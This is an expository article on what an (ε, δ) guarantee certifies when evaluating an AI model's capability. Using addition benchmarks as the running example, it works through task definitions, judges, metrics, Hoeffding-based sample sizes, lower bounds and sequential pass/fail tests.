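# The (epsilon, delta) guarantee for evaluating a model's capability: what it certifies and what its probability ranges over

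## Models, tasks, responses and capabilities

Capability evaluation tests how well an AI model does some kind of work, such as adding numbers, writing code or refusing dangerous requests. A tester asks the model a finite number of questions, scores the answers and reports an estimate of its capability. An (ε, δ) guarantee means, roughly, that the estimate lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines this guarantee for AI models in general. The definition requires first defining the "true value", which takes some formal setup.

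Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. A score of 97 out of 100 describes a model's performance on those 100 questions, but people usually draw a much broader conclusion from it, such as "this model can add". Even for whole numbers from 0 to 999, there are 1,000,000 possible pairs to add. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Google, reports a test that used 100 random additions for each number length from 1 to 100 digits. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so the test covered one in 8,100 pairs at that length. A tester could check every addition up to 999, but checking every case is not possible for most capabilities. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) makes the same criticism of reading tests, which contain only a tiny fraction of the prompts that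 a user might write.

The US standards institute NIST, in its *New Report* of February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Wu and colleagues go further and ask for an explicit description of that universe.

### From an item to a response

An item is one test instance. In the addition example, it is a pair (a, b) with a prompt that asks for the sum. Bie and colleagues used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The prompt's wording is part of the item and can change the result. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 5,000 additions of three-digit numbers. It got 93.4% right from a bare prompt such as "147 + 255 =", and 96.5% when one solved example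 came first.

A task consists of a probability distribution Q over items, which fixes how likely each item is to come up, and a judge φ, which is the rule for scoring an output. One round of testing has three steps.

1. The evaluator draws an item I from Q.
2. The model f receives I and produces a raw output O. It may answer at random, in which case the item settles only the probabilities of the various outputs. In symbols, O ~ f(· | I).
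3. The judge takes the item and the output and returns the response, L = φ(I, O).

The evaluator sees only L. For addition, the obvious judge returns 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the response is also a loss.

Even here, defining the judge involves choices. Bie and colleagues strip the commas from the output, pick out the run of digits closest to the true sum, and count the answer as correct if that run matches exactly. When the true sum is 1234, their judge accepts "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999." but rejects "1 234" because of the space. They call this rule lenient. A stricter rule that required the bare number would also reject "The answer is 1234." Neither judge is wrong, because the framework treats the judge as part of the task, so changing the judge defines a new task with its own true value.

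The response L is a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on chance. Its distribution lists the values it can take and the probability of each. The response distribution of a model on a task is the distribution of L over one run of the three steps. If L can only be 0 or 1, the probability of a 1 describes the distribution completely, and it is called a Bernoulli distribution. Suppose that a model, asked for 147 + 255, writes 402 seven times in ten and 302 the other three. Its response on that pair is 1 with probability 0.3, and a response of 1 shows that the answer was wrong but not which number the model wrote.

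The expected loss, which Wu and colleagues also call the task risk, is the mean of the response distribution, μ = E[L]. When the loss is either 0 or 1, this is the probability of a wrong answer, which is 0.3 in the example.

Much of what follows relies on independence. Two random variables are independent if the probability that both take given values is the product of the separate probabilities, so knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the other. Wu and colleagues treat repeated runs of the same task as independent draws from one response distribution. Under that assumption, if a single run of 147 + 255 goes wrong with probability 0.3, two runs both go wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the system stored its first answer and returned it the second time, both runs would go wrong with probability 0.3.

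Bie and colleagues tested whether errors are independent in one case, within single answers to addition problems. Models often make mistakes at a "close carry", a column whose digits add to exactly 9 or 10, by carrying a one when they should not or dropping one they should keep. If a model errs at each close carry independently with probability p, the probability that it correctly answers a problem with n close carries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 15, that is about 0.86. On problems with 15 close carries, the independence assumption often predicted the position of the first error well, and it did best for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Its predictions were less accurate for several other models, which erred at the last close carry less often than predicted.

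### Addition as one task or as a million

A capability claim is about a set of tasks, the task family T, and addition can be divided into tasks in more than one way. It can be a single task whose distribution Q gives each of the 1,000,000 pairs the same probability, or it can be a million tasks with one item each, in which case the draw in step 1 has only one possible result. Wu and colleagues use the second division in their addition example. Two versions of their paper are in circulation, and one of them does not separate items from tasks.

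The choice of tasks determines which questions one can ask. With a single task, there is one response distribution, and it gives only the overall probability of an error. Because it averages over all the pairs, it doesn't show whether the errors are spread across them or concentrated on a few. With a million tasks, one for each pair, every pair has its own response distribution, and one can still compute the overall error rate.

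Average accuracy depends on how the cases are weighted. Baeumel and colleagues propose that small models choose the first digit of a sum by looking only one column ahead. This rule fails when the tens digits add to 9, because the carry then depends on the units and the model has to guess. They calculate an expected first-digit accuracy of 97.4% by giving equal weight to each of the 19 possible sums of two digits. But the sums are not equally common. Ten of the 100 combinations of tens digits add to 9, so the same rule gives 95% on pairs drawn uniformly.

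### Capabilities

Wu and colleagues define a capability as a functional of the model that depends only on its response distributions over the tasks in T. A functional is a rule that takes a model and returns a value, which may be a number or a list of numbers. Two models with the same response distribution on every task in T therefore have the same capability, even if they work differently inside. The length of an answer, or the reasoning that led to it, affects the capability only if the judge scores it.

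The addition model gets the pair (a, b) wrong with probability μ(a, b). Its risk profile is the list of all 1,000,000 of these probabilities. The profile is itself a capability, and three single numbers can be computed from it.

The first is the error rate over all pairs, the plain average of the list. The second is the worst-case risk, the largest value in the list. The third is the number of pairs the model gets wrong. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, this is an ordinary count, and Wu and colleagues use such a count for Boolean circuits, which are deterministic. For a model that answers at random, the natural convention is to add up the values μ(a, b), which gives the expected number of wrong answers in one pass through the list. In both cases, the third number is a million times the first.

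Three invented models show how these numbers come apart.

| Model | Error rate | Worst-case risk | Wrong answers in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on every pair with probability 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Always wrong when the two numbers are equal, otherwise right | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Guesses the carry by a fair coin when the tens digits add to 9, otherwise right | 0.05 | 0.5 | 50,000 |

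The top two models have the same error rate, but the second is a poor choice for doubling a number. The third model's error rate is fifty times as high as theirs, but its worst-case risk is lower than the second's.

Mistral-7B resembles the third model. Baeumel and colleagues sorted additions by their pattern of carries into five sets of 100. Mistral-7B got 99, 100 and 100 right on the three sets where looking one column ahead is enough, but 77 and 71 on the two where the tens digits add to 9. Its 93.4% accuracy on the general set doesn't show this difference. Its accuracy on the worst single pair is probably well below 71%. Baeumel and colleagues ran their models at a low temperature, which makes the output nearly the same every time, so the model will mostly fail again on a pair it fails once, and its expected loss on that pair will be close to 1.

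The definition of a capability does not include a test. The addition model's error rate has a value whether or not anyone measures it, and Wu and colleagues state that a capability does not by itself specify how to measure it.

An estimate of a capability is a guess at its value and belongs to the same output space, which is the numbers from 0 to 1 for an error rate and lists of a million such numbers for a risk profile. Measuring how far off the estimate is requires a metric, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between x and y. The distance is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x and y are equal. It is the same in both directions, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means that the distance from x to z is never greater than the total distance through y.

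For single numbers, the usual metric is the absolute difference |x − y|, so an estimate of 0.04 for a true error rate of 0.05 is off by 0.01. For lists, a common choice is the largest difference in any one coordinate, max |xᵢ − yᵢ|. If three pairs have true expected losses of 0, 0.5 and 0.1, and the estimates are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.4, which is the difference in the second entry.

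### What the setup assumes

The model stays fixed throughout the evaluation, and the evaluator learns about it only by sending items and recording responses. "Model" means the whole system under test, including any tools. Bie and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code, and these count as two models in this framework. The version with code did much better on long numbers, though it still made mistakes when it failed to use the tool or miscopied the result.

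The evaluator does not know which model it is evaluating, only that the model belongs to some model family F, such as all trained checkpoints of a language model or all Boolean circuits up to a given size.

Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator fully knows the task family when designing the test, and they leave partial knowledge to future work. This is easy to satisfy for addition, since anyone can list the pairs and compute the sums. It is much harder to satisfy for a claim such as "behaves safely across diverse prompts", because nobody has the list of prompts or knows how often each will come up. The assumption does not weaken their negative results, because if an evaluator who knows the whole family cannot certify a capability, one who knows less cannot either. Their positive results do depend on it, and an evaluator who assumes the wrong distribution may accurately estimate the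 wrong quantity.

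## The definition and the simplest protocol that meets it

An evaluator who knows the task family still needs an evaluation protocol, which consists of a rule for choosing the items to query, I₁, …, Iₙ, and an estimator. The choice of items may involve random draws and may depend on earlier responses. The estimator takes the transcript, which is the record of items and responses (I₁, L₁), …, (Iₙ, Lₙ), and returns an estimate, Ĉ.

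Let C be a capability, F a model family and d a metric on the output space. Choose a tolerance ε > 0 and a failure probability δ between 0 and 1. In the definition of Wu and colleagues, a protocol (ε, δ)-evaluates C over F if, for every model f in F,

Pr(d(Ĉ, C(f)) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose the capability is the addition model's error rate and ε = δ = 0.05. A protocol then meets the definition if its estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.05 of the true error rate, whichever model in F is being tested.

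### The order of the clauses

The definition requires a protocol such that, for every model f in F, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator has to write down the protocol knowing only that the model belongs to F. The probability is then taken with both the protocol and the model fixed.

This order matters because the requirement would be trivial to meet if the evaluator could pick the protocol after learning which model was under test. For a model with an error rate of 0.03, a protocol that asks the model nothing and always reports 0.03 would never fail.

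Moving "for every f" inside the probability would make the requirement much harder, because a single run of the protocol would have to give a good estimate for all the models at once. Suppose the evaluator draws 738 addition pairs at random and F contains every possible model. Whatever the draw, some model in F gets those 738 pairs right and all the others wrong, so its measured error rate is 0 and its true error rate is above 0.999. The protocol can still meet the definition, because the definition applies to each model separately, and for any one model such a misleading draw is very unlikely. A developer can produce such a model by training it on the test questions after the draw, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

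The bound δ applies to each model separately. A protocol that succeeds 99% of the time on almost every model in F but only 90% of the time on one does not meet the definition at δ = 0.05. The true value C(f) is a constant, and the probability is over the protocol's random choices and the responses.

### Finitely many queries

Wu and colleagues call a protocol (ε, δ)-generalizable if it meets the guarantee with a finite number of queries. The finite limit matters when the task family is infinite, as with the addition of whole numbers of any length, but it is a weak restriction for the 1,000,000 pairs. If every model in F always gives the same answer to the same prompt, asking about each pair once gives the exact error rate. If the answers vary randomly, the evaluator can ask about each pair many times to estimate the error rate.

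The sample complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some protocol meets the guarantee. It depends on the capability, the family, the metric, ε and δ. To prove that it is at most n, it is enough to find one protocol that meets the guarantee with n queries. Proving that it is at least n is harder, because the argument has to rule out every protocol that uses fewer than n queries, including those that choose each item based on all earlier responses.

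### Drawing pairs at random

Take the error rate over all 1,000,000 pairs as the capability, and write μ for its true value. The simplest protocol draws n pairs uniformly and independently, with repeats allowed. It reports the share of wrong answers, which is the average of the responses:

Ĉ = (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n.

Each response has mean μ because every pair is equally likely to be drawn. The responses are independent, given the earlier assumption about repeated runs.

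Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem of probability, limits how far such an average can stray. For n independent random variables with mean μ and values between 0 and 1,

Pr(|Ĉ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The proof starts with overestimates.

1. For any s > 0, Ĉ − μ is at least ε exactly when e^(sn(Ĉ − μ)) is at least e^(snε). Markov's inequality states that a variable which is never negative has probability at most m/t of reaching t, where m is its mean. So the probability of an overestimate of ε or more is at most the mean of e^(sn(Ĉ − μ)) divided by e^(snε).
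2. Because the responses are independent, the mean of e^(sn(Ĉ − μ)) is the product of the n separate means of e^(s(Lᵢ − μ)). A lemma of Hoeffding's shows that each of these is at most e^(s²/8) when Lᵢ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The bound is now e^(ns²/8 − snε). It is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

The same argument gives the same bound for underestimates, and adding the two produces the factor of 2.

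To meet the guarantee, it is enough that 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) = ln 40 is about 3.689 and 2ε² is 0.005. The quotient is 737.8, so 738 queries are enough. Other choices of ε and δ give the following numbers of queries.

| Tolerance ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |
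| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 | 3,800,452 |

Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles the number of queries, but making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by a hundred. At ε = 0.001, the formula calls for more queries than there are pairs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same pair, it is then better to ask about every pair once.

The formula does not include the number of possible pairs, so 738 queries would also be enough for additions of 100-digit numbers. Nor does it include the model family F, which can contain every possible model. Wu and colleagues point out that this kind of estimate requires only independent draws from a single distribution, with no assumption about the model's structure. When they restate the guarantee for expected losses, they require it to hold for every model and every loss function with values between 0 and 1.

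A sample of 738 queries is sufficient but larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any variables between 0 and 1, and it is somewhat loose for responses that can only be 0 or 1. For these, the usual normal approximation gives about 385 queries, even when the error rate is 0.5, the hardest value to estimate.

If F is broad, no other protocol improves much on the formula. Goldreich's *A Computational Perspective on Sampling* surveys algorithms that estimate the average of a function with values between 0 and 1. He gives a query count of order log(1/δ)/ε², which is close to the lower bound for any algorithm. A better algorithm can still use fewer coin tosses. Drawing one pair out of a million takes about 20 tosses of a fair coin, so 738 independent draws take nearly 15,000. Goldreich presents an algorithm that would need a total of only about 20 tosses plus a number that grows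 with the logarithms of 1/ε and 1/δ.

### When no estimator can work

Uniform draws do much worse on other capabilities. A perfect model, f₀, has a worst-case risk of 0, while f₁, the earlier model that errs on every pair of equal numbers and on no others, has a worst-case risk of 1. The chance that 738 uniform draws include no pair of equal numbers is 0.999⁷³⁸, or about 0.48. When that happens, both models answer every question correctly, and no estimator can distinguish them from the transcript.

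To state this difficulty in general, let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the transcript when the protocol runs on f₀ and on f₁. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference |P₀(A) − P₁(A)| over all events A determined by the transcript. It is 0 if P₀ and P₁ are identical and 1 if the transcript is always enough to tell which model produced it.

Suppose that the two capabilities differ by more than 2ε, so that d(C(f₀), C(f₁)) > 2ε. A protocol can then meet the guarantee on both models only if

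TV(P₀, P₁) ≥ 1 − 2δ.

To prove this, let A₀ be the event that the estimate lies within ε of C(f₀), and let A₁ be the event that it lies within ε of C(f₁). These events cannot both happen, because the triangle inequality would then put C(f₀) and C(f₁) at most 2ε apart. The guarantee gives P₀(A₀) ≥ 1 − δ and P₁(A₁) ≥ 1 − δ. Since A₀ and A₁ exclude each other, P₁(A₀) ≤ δ. The probability of A₀ therefore differs by at least 1 − 2δ between the two distributions, so their total variation distance is at least 1 − 2δ.

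Wu and colleagues prove a similar lemma for the expected loss on one task. They turn the estimate into a test that picks one of the two models based on whether the estimate falls above or below the midpoint of their true values. The triangle inequality argument gives the same kind of result for any capability and any metric.

For the two addition models, the total variation distance after 738 uniform draws is the chance of drawing at least one pair of equal numbers, which is 0.52. The guarantee requires a distance of at least 0.9 when δ = 0.05, so 738 uniform draws cannot meet it for the worst-case risk at any tolerance below 0.5, whatever the estimator. Telling just these two models apart by uniform draws takes 2,302 queries. An evaluator who suspected this flaw could tell them apart with one query, such as 5 + 5.

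The same condition gives a lower bound for the plain error rate. Suppose F contains two models, one that errs on each item with probability just under 0.45 and one with probability just over 0.55. Their error rates differ by slightly more than 0.1, which is 2ε for ε = 0.05. Choosing items carefully does not help, because each model is equally likely to err on all of them. The responses are equivalent to n tosses of one of two biased coins, and the total variation distance does not reach 0.9 until n is about 270. For ε = δ = 0.05, the sample complexity of the error rate is therefore at least about 270 and at most 738.

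### Items outside the target tasks

Well-chosen items can make two models easier to tell apart, even if those items are not among the target tasks. Under the rule that Bie and colleagues tested, a model errs independently at each close carry with probability p. On a sum with one close carry, a model with p = 0.01 fails 1% of the time and one with p = 0.001 fails 0.1% of the time. On a sum with 50 close carries, which needs numbers far longer than 999, they fail about 39% and 5% of the time. If every model in F followed this rule, long additions would be an efficient way to measure performance on short ones.

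Wu and colleagues allow such queries, but in both versions of their paper they define the judge as part of a task. A query to an item that belongs to no target task therefore has no judge, and so no response to enter in the transcript. In the version that separates items from tasks, if an item belongs to two tasks, one with a lenient judge and the other with a strict one, naming the item does not determine which judge scores the output.

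The repair is to make each query a pair of an item and a judge. The evaluator chooses the judge from a fixed set J, which contains the judges of all the target tasks and possibly others. Every judge in J must be able to score outputs on every item the evaluator may query. The transcript then records the item, the judge and the response. The guarantee and the proof about two models keep the same form.

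The problem's description must include the set J, because J affects the sample complexity. If the judge returned the model's whole answer, such as 302 for 147 + 255, the evaluator could see that the model had probably dropped a carry, and might then need fewer queries than with a pass/fail judge.

If all the tasks share one judge that works on every item, J has a single member and the extra notation is unnecessary. Addition is such a case, since "does the answer equal a + b?" makes sense for numbers of any size. The gap is in the general definition, and the theorems of Wu and colleagues avoid it. Their results on expected loss use one known loss function for all inputs, and in their results on Boolean circuits the task family already contains every input.

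### Earlier guarantees of the same form

Statisticians and computer scientists used guarantees of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI models. In the theory of confidence intervals that Jerzy Neyman published in 1937, the probabilities of the observations depend on unknown constants. The statistician computes a lower and an upper limit from the sample. The interval between them must contain the constant of interest with a chosen probability, such as 0.99, whatever the values of that constant and the others. The limits are random because they depend on the random sample, but the constant is fixed.

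The models in F correspond to Neyman's possible constants. When the capability is a single number, an (ε, δ) guarantee means that the interval from Ĉ − ε to Ĉ + ε contains C(f) with probability at least 1 − δ. Neyman's intervals can vary in width from sample to sample, but here the evaluator fixes the width in advance and must use enough queries for the guarantee to hold.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked for a similar guarantee from a learning algorithm, in an approach later called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The algorithm receives random examples of an unknown concept and must produce a program that recognizes it. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the program must never accept a wrong case, and the true cases it misses must have total probability at most 1/h. This must hold for every concept in a class and every probability distribution over the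 examples. The number h sets both the accuracy and the confidence. Valiant remarks that two separate parameters, which correspond to ε and δ, would be more precise.

Learning in this sense requires more than evaluation, because the output must match the unknown object on almost all cases. An evaluator can estimate a model's error rate on additions without being able to predict which additions it will get wrong. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in feasible time, whereas Wu and colleagues count only queries and don't limit computation.

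The phrase "(ε, δ)-approximation" comes from work on randomized algorithms. In the 1980s, Richard Karp and Michael Luby studied algorithms that use random sampling to estimate quantities too large to count directly, such as the number of ways to make a logical formula true. The guarantee had to hold for every input, and all the randomness came from the algorithm's own choices. Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, considered the mean of a random variable known only to lie between 0 and 1. An evaluator who estimates an error rate from random draws faces the same problem. The guarantee holds for every distribution on that range, and the randomness comes from the samples. According to Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013), this work gave the first exact solution to estimating a mean to a fixed relative precision. A 1969 method reached the promised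 probability only in the limit as ε shrank to zero.

Relative precision means the error must be at most ε times the true value. For rare errors this is much more demanding than a fixed tolerance. If a model's error rate is 0.001, an estimate of 0 is acceptable at a fixed tolerance of 0.05, but at a relative tolerance of 0.05 the estimate must lie between 0.00095 and 0.00105. Kunsch, Novak and Rudolf (2018), in *Solvable Integration Problems and Optimal Sample Size Selection*, describe a simple stopping rule: keep sampling until the total (in the addition example, the number of wrong answers) reaches a threshold of roughly log(1/δ)/ε². For ε = δ = 0.05 the threshold is about 1,200, ignoring constant factors. A model with an error rate of 0.05 takes about 24,000 queries to reach it, and a model with an error rate of 0.001 takes about 1.2 million.

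Kunsch and colleagues study a guarantee with almost exactly the form used for AI models. The quantity to estimate is the integral of an unknown function f, which here means f's average under a known probability distribution. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-approximating on a class of functions if, for every f in the class, its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Since f is fixed, the probability comes from the algorithm's random choices. The algorithm must use a finite number of function values, but that number may depend on f and need not be bounded over the class.

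They allow this because the values of f can be arbitrarily large, in which case no fixed number of queries is enough. The condition on two models shows why. Suppose that the loss is an amount of money with no upper limit. One model never loses anything, and another loses M dollars with probability p on each query. In n queries, the chance of seeing any loss is at most np, which is negligible if p is small enough. The second model's expected loss is pM, which can still be arbitrarily large if M is large enough. A flexible stopping rule does not help, because the evaluator still has to stop at some point after seeing only zeros.

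Kunsch and colleagues prove that no algorithm succeeds on all functions that have an integral, even if the functions are smooth. They give an algorithm that succeeds on functions whose rare extreme values are not too large compared with their typical spread. It uses a pilot sample to estimate the spread and then decides how many more samples to draw. Estimating an error rate needs no restriction on extreme values, because each response is scored 0 or 1.

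## How the metric gives the tolerance its meaning

The guarantee requires the distance d(Ĉ, C(f)) to be at most ε, so a value of ε means nothing until the evaluator names the metric d. Suppose the capability is an error rate between 0 and 1, and d is the absolute difference. A protocol that makes no queries and always outputs 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so it meets the guarantee at ε = 1/2 for every model and every δ. If the evaluator instead expresses the error rate in percent and keeps ε = 1/2, the estimate must lie within half a percentage point of the truth, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that 73,778 queries are enough at δ = 0.05.

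The same check works for any capability. If some point of the output space lies within ε of the capability's value for every model in F, a protocol can meet the guarantee by reporting that point without querying the model.

### Rates and counts

If a model always gives the same answer to the same pair, the number of pairs it gets wrong is its error rate times a million. With 738 queries, an evaluator estimates the error rate to within 0.05 at δ = 0.05, and so the number of wrong pairs to within 50,000. To estimate that number to within 50, the evaluator needs the error rate to within 0.00005.

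No protocol can do this with 2,475 queries. Suppose F contains a perfect model and, for every set S of 101 pairs, a model that is wrong on exactly the pairs in S. The evaluator receives the perfect model if a fair coin lands heads, and otherwise a model whose set S is drawn uniformly at random.

1. Settle the protocol's own random choices in advance. As long as every response is a pass, the protocol then works through one particular list of at most 2,475 pairs.
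2. Each pair on the list belongs to S with probability 101/1,000,000. The chance that S contains at least one of them is therefore at most 2,475 × 101/1,000,000, which is just under 1/4.
3. If S contains none of them, the transcript is the same as for the perfect model, and so is the estimate. Call this estimate a.
4. The number a cannot lie within 50 of both 0 and 101. If a is above 50, the protocol fails whenever the coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2. If a is 50 or less, it fails whenever the coin lands tails and S misses the list, which has probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

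The failure probability is at least 3/8 in both cases. This holds however the protocol's random choices turn out, so it also holds on average over them. Since this probability is an average over the models, at least one model in F makes the protocol fail with probability at least 3/8. Wu and colleagues use this argument for Boolean circuits, where they also have to show that a small circuit can hide its failures in this way.

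A somewhat larger sample doesn't help much. If an evaluator draws pairs without repeats and scales up the sample's share of wrong answers, evaluating a model that is wrong on half of the pairs takes about 997,000 queries at ε = 50 and δ = 0.05.

### Two metrics on a risk profile

For a risk profile, the largest difference in any one entry is a strict metric. If it is at most 0.05, every entry of the estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. Wu and colleagues use this metric in their guarantee for risk profiles. The average difference over all 1,000,000 entries is less strict. An average of 0.05 allows 50,000 entries to be off by 1, the largest possible error.

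The earlier model errs only on the 1,000 pairs of equal numbers. A profile of zeros, which would mean the model never errs, differs from the true profile by only 0.001 on average, but the largest difference is 1. An evaluator who cares about doubling should therefore not use the average difference.

Even the average difference is a much stricter measure than the error rate. Suppose an estimate places the model's 1,000 failures on 1,000 other pairs, all of which the model gets right. The estimated error rate is exactly correct because the mistakes cancel, but the average difference between the profiles is 0.002.

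The number of queries needed depends on the metric. Let F contain every model that always gives the same answer to the same pair. If an evaluator asks about 900,000 of the million pairs and enters 1/2 for the rest, the average difference is exactly 0.05. Keeping the largest difference within 0.05 requires asking about every pair, because no entry for an omitted pair is within 0.05 of both 0 and 1. Estimating only the error rate takes at most 738 queries at the same tolerance and δ = 0.05.

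### Carrying a guarantee over to other capabilities

An evaluator who has estimated a risk profile will usually want to compute something from it, such as the worst-case risk. Let g be a function that turns values of a capability C into values of another capability, and let d′ be the metric on the new output space. Mathematicians call g L-Lipschitz if, for all x and y,

d′(g(x), g(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y).

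In words, g magnifies distances by at most a factor of L. So if a protocol (ε, δ)-evaluates C over F, then replacing its estimate Ĉ with g(Ĉ) gives a protocol that (Lε, δ)-evaluates g(C) over F.

This follows because, for any model f in F, d(Ĉ, C(f)) ≤ ε implies d′(g(Ĉ), g(C(f))) ≤ Lε by the Lipschitz condition. The first inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so the second does too.

For the worst-case risk, let x and y be two profiles whose largest difference is D, and let t be the pair where x has its largest entry. Then max x = xₜ ≤ yₜ + D ≤ max y + D, and the same holds with x and y swapped. So the two maxima differ by at most D, and L = 1. The mean also has L = 1, because the difference between two means is at most the average difference, which is at most the largest difference.

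When the metric is the average difference, changing one entry from 0 to 1 moves the profile by only one millionth but can raise the worst-case risk, which is the maximum entry, by 1.

| Capability computed from the profile | L for the largest difference | L for the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case risk | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected wrong answers in one pass | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

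If the average difference is at most 0.05, the lemma bounds the error in the worst-case risk by 50,000. This bound is uninformative because the risk lies between 0 and 1.

If every entry of the estimated profile is within 0.05 of its true value, then the profile's maximum, its mean and any other quantity with L = 1 are also within 0.05 of their true values. The evaluator can therefore report any number of these quantities, and the chance that at least one is off by more than 0.05 is still at most δ.

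The lemma shows that evaluating g(C) at tolerance Lε takes no more queries than evaluating C at tolerance ε. It can take far fewer, as it does for the error rate.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Many evaluations end in a verdict rather than a number. Suppose a model passes if its error rate is at most 0.05 and otherwise fails. The output space then has two points, and the natural metric is the discrete metric, which assigns distance 0 to equal verdicts and 1 to different ones. Any verdict satisfies the guarantee if ε is 1 or more, while every ε below 1 requires the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ.

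The lemma does not help here because no finite L is large enough. An error rate of 0.05 passes and any higher rate, such as 0.0500001, fails, so two rates can be arbitrarily close while their verdicts are a distance of 1 apart.

If the models answer at random, no other method helps either. Suppose one model errs on every pair with probability 0.05 and another with probability 0.05 + η. The total variation distance between the two models is η for one response and at most nη for n responses, however the evaluator chooses the pairs. The condition on two models from the previous section requires a distance of at least 0.9 at δ = 0.05, so n must be at least 0.9/η. Since η can be arbitrarily small, no number of queries is enough for all models. Querying until the evidence looks clear doesn't help either, because the evaluator must eventually stop when testing the model with an error rate of exactly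 0.05, and a model with a small enough η will produce the same record almost as often.

The usual repair is to set two thresholds and place no requirement on the verdict for a system that falls between them. Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability*, does this for AI systems whose answers vary randomly. Wang defines a system's reliability p as the probability that it answers a randomly drawn query correctly, which is one minus the error rate. With thresholds p₀ < p₁, the verdict "unreliable" must have probability at most δ if p ≥ p₁, and the verdict "reliable" must have probability at most δ if p ≤ p₀. (Wang writes ε for what is called δ here.)

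The gap removes the awkward models from F in the (ε, δ) definition. For the remaining models, a protocol that meets Wang's condition also meets the definition with the discrete metric and any ε below 1.

Wang's protocol is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It keeps a running score L, which starts at 0.

1. Draw a query at random and check the answer.
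2. After a correct answer, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is positive. After a wrong one, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.
3. Stop when L reaches A or −A, where A = ln((1 − δ/2)/(δ/2)). Report "reliable" at the upper limit and "unreliable" at the lower one.

If p₀ = 0.90, p₁ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, then A is about 3.66. A correct answer adds 0.054 and a wrong one subtracts 0.693, so each wrong answer cancels about 13 correct ones. The test ends with a pass if the first 68 answers are all correct, and with a fail if the first six are all wrong.

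Wang's main bound is on the average number of queries N. For every system with p ≥ p₁,

E[N] ≤ (A + s)/D(p₁‖p₀),

where s is the size of the larger of the two steps and

D(p₁‖p₀) = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

D is the average amount by which one query raises the score when p = p₁. Dividing the distance to the upper limit by D gives the typical number of queries needed to reach it, and s allows for overshooting the limit. In the example, D is about 0.0167 and the bound is 261 queries. A system with p ≤ p₀ has a similar bound of 211 queries.

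Wang also proves that no test can do much better, even if it chooses its queries based on earlier answers. If every query has the same chance p of a correct answer, either p₁ or p₀, any test that meets the condition needs at least D(1 − δ‖δ)/D(p₁‖p₀) queries on average when p = p₁. This bound is 159 in the example. For fixed thresholds, the upper and lower bounds agree to leading order as δ goes to zero.

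The width of the gap affects the number of queries far more than δ does. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the bound from 261 to 400. Making the gap five times narrower, by moving the lower threshold from 0.90 to 0.94, raises it to about 4,100. For small gaps, the number of queries grows roughly as ln(1/δ) divided by the square of the gap.

These numbers are averages, and a single run can take longer. Wang warns that the test can also take much longer when p lies inside the gap. In the example, it takes longest near p = 0.928, where the steps average zero and the score has no steady drift. Wald's methods put the average there between about 360 and 510 queries. An evaluator with a limited budget can stop early and report "inconclusive", but the guarantee doesn't cover that outcome.

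An ordinary estimate of the error rate also gives a two-threshold verdict, but it needs more queries. A ramp replaces the sudden jump from pass to fail. It is 1 for error rates up to 0.05, 0 for rates from 0.10 upwards, and a straight line in between. The ramp is 20-Lipschitz, so if the estimated error rate is off by less than 0.025, the ramp's value is off by less than 1/2. Rounding that value to 0 or 1 then gives the right verdict for every model whose true error rate is not between 0.05 and 0.10. Hoeffding's inequality gives 2,952 queries for this, compared with Wang's average of at most 261.

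### Relative error for rare failures

For rare failures, an evaluator may need the relative precision described in the previous section. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) points out that when a mean is small, an estimate with a small absolute error typically has a large relative error.

The relative error |p̂ − p|/p of an estimate p̂ is not a metric, because it is not symmetric. An estimate of 0.002 for a true rate of 0.001 is off by 100%, but an estimate of 0.001 for a true rate of 0.002 is off by 50%. The distance |ln p̂ − ln p| is a metric on positive numbers and nearly equals the relative error when the error is small. In this metric, 0.001 is as far from 0.0001 as 1 is from 0.1. Rates between 0 and 1 can be arbitrarily far apart, so no constant estimate is close to all of them.

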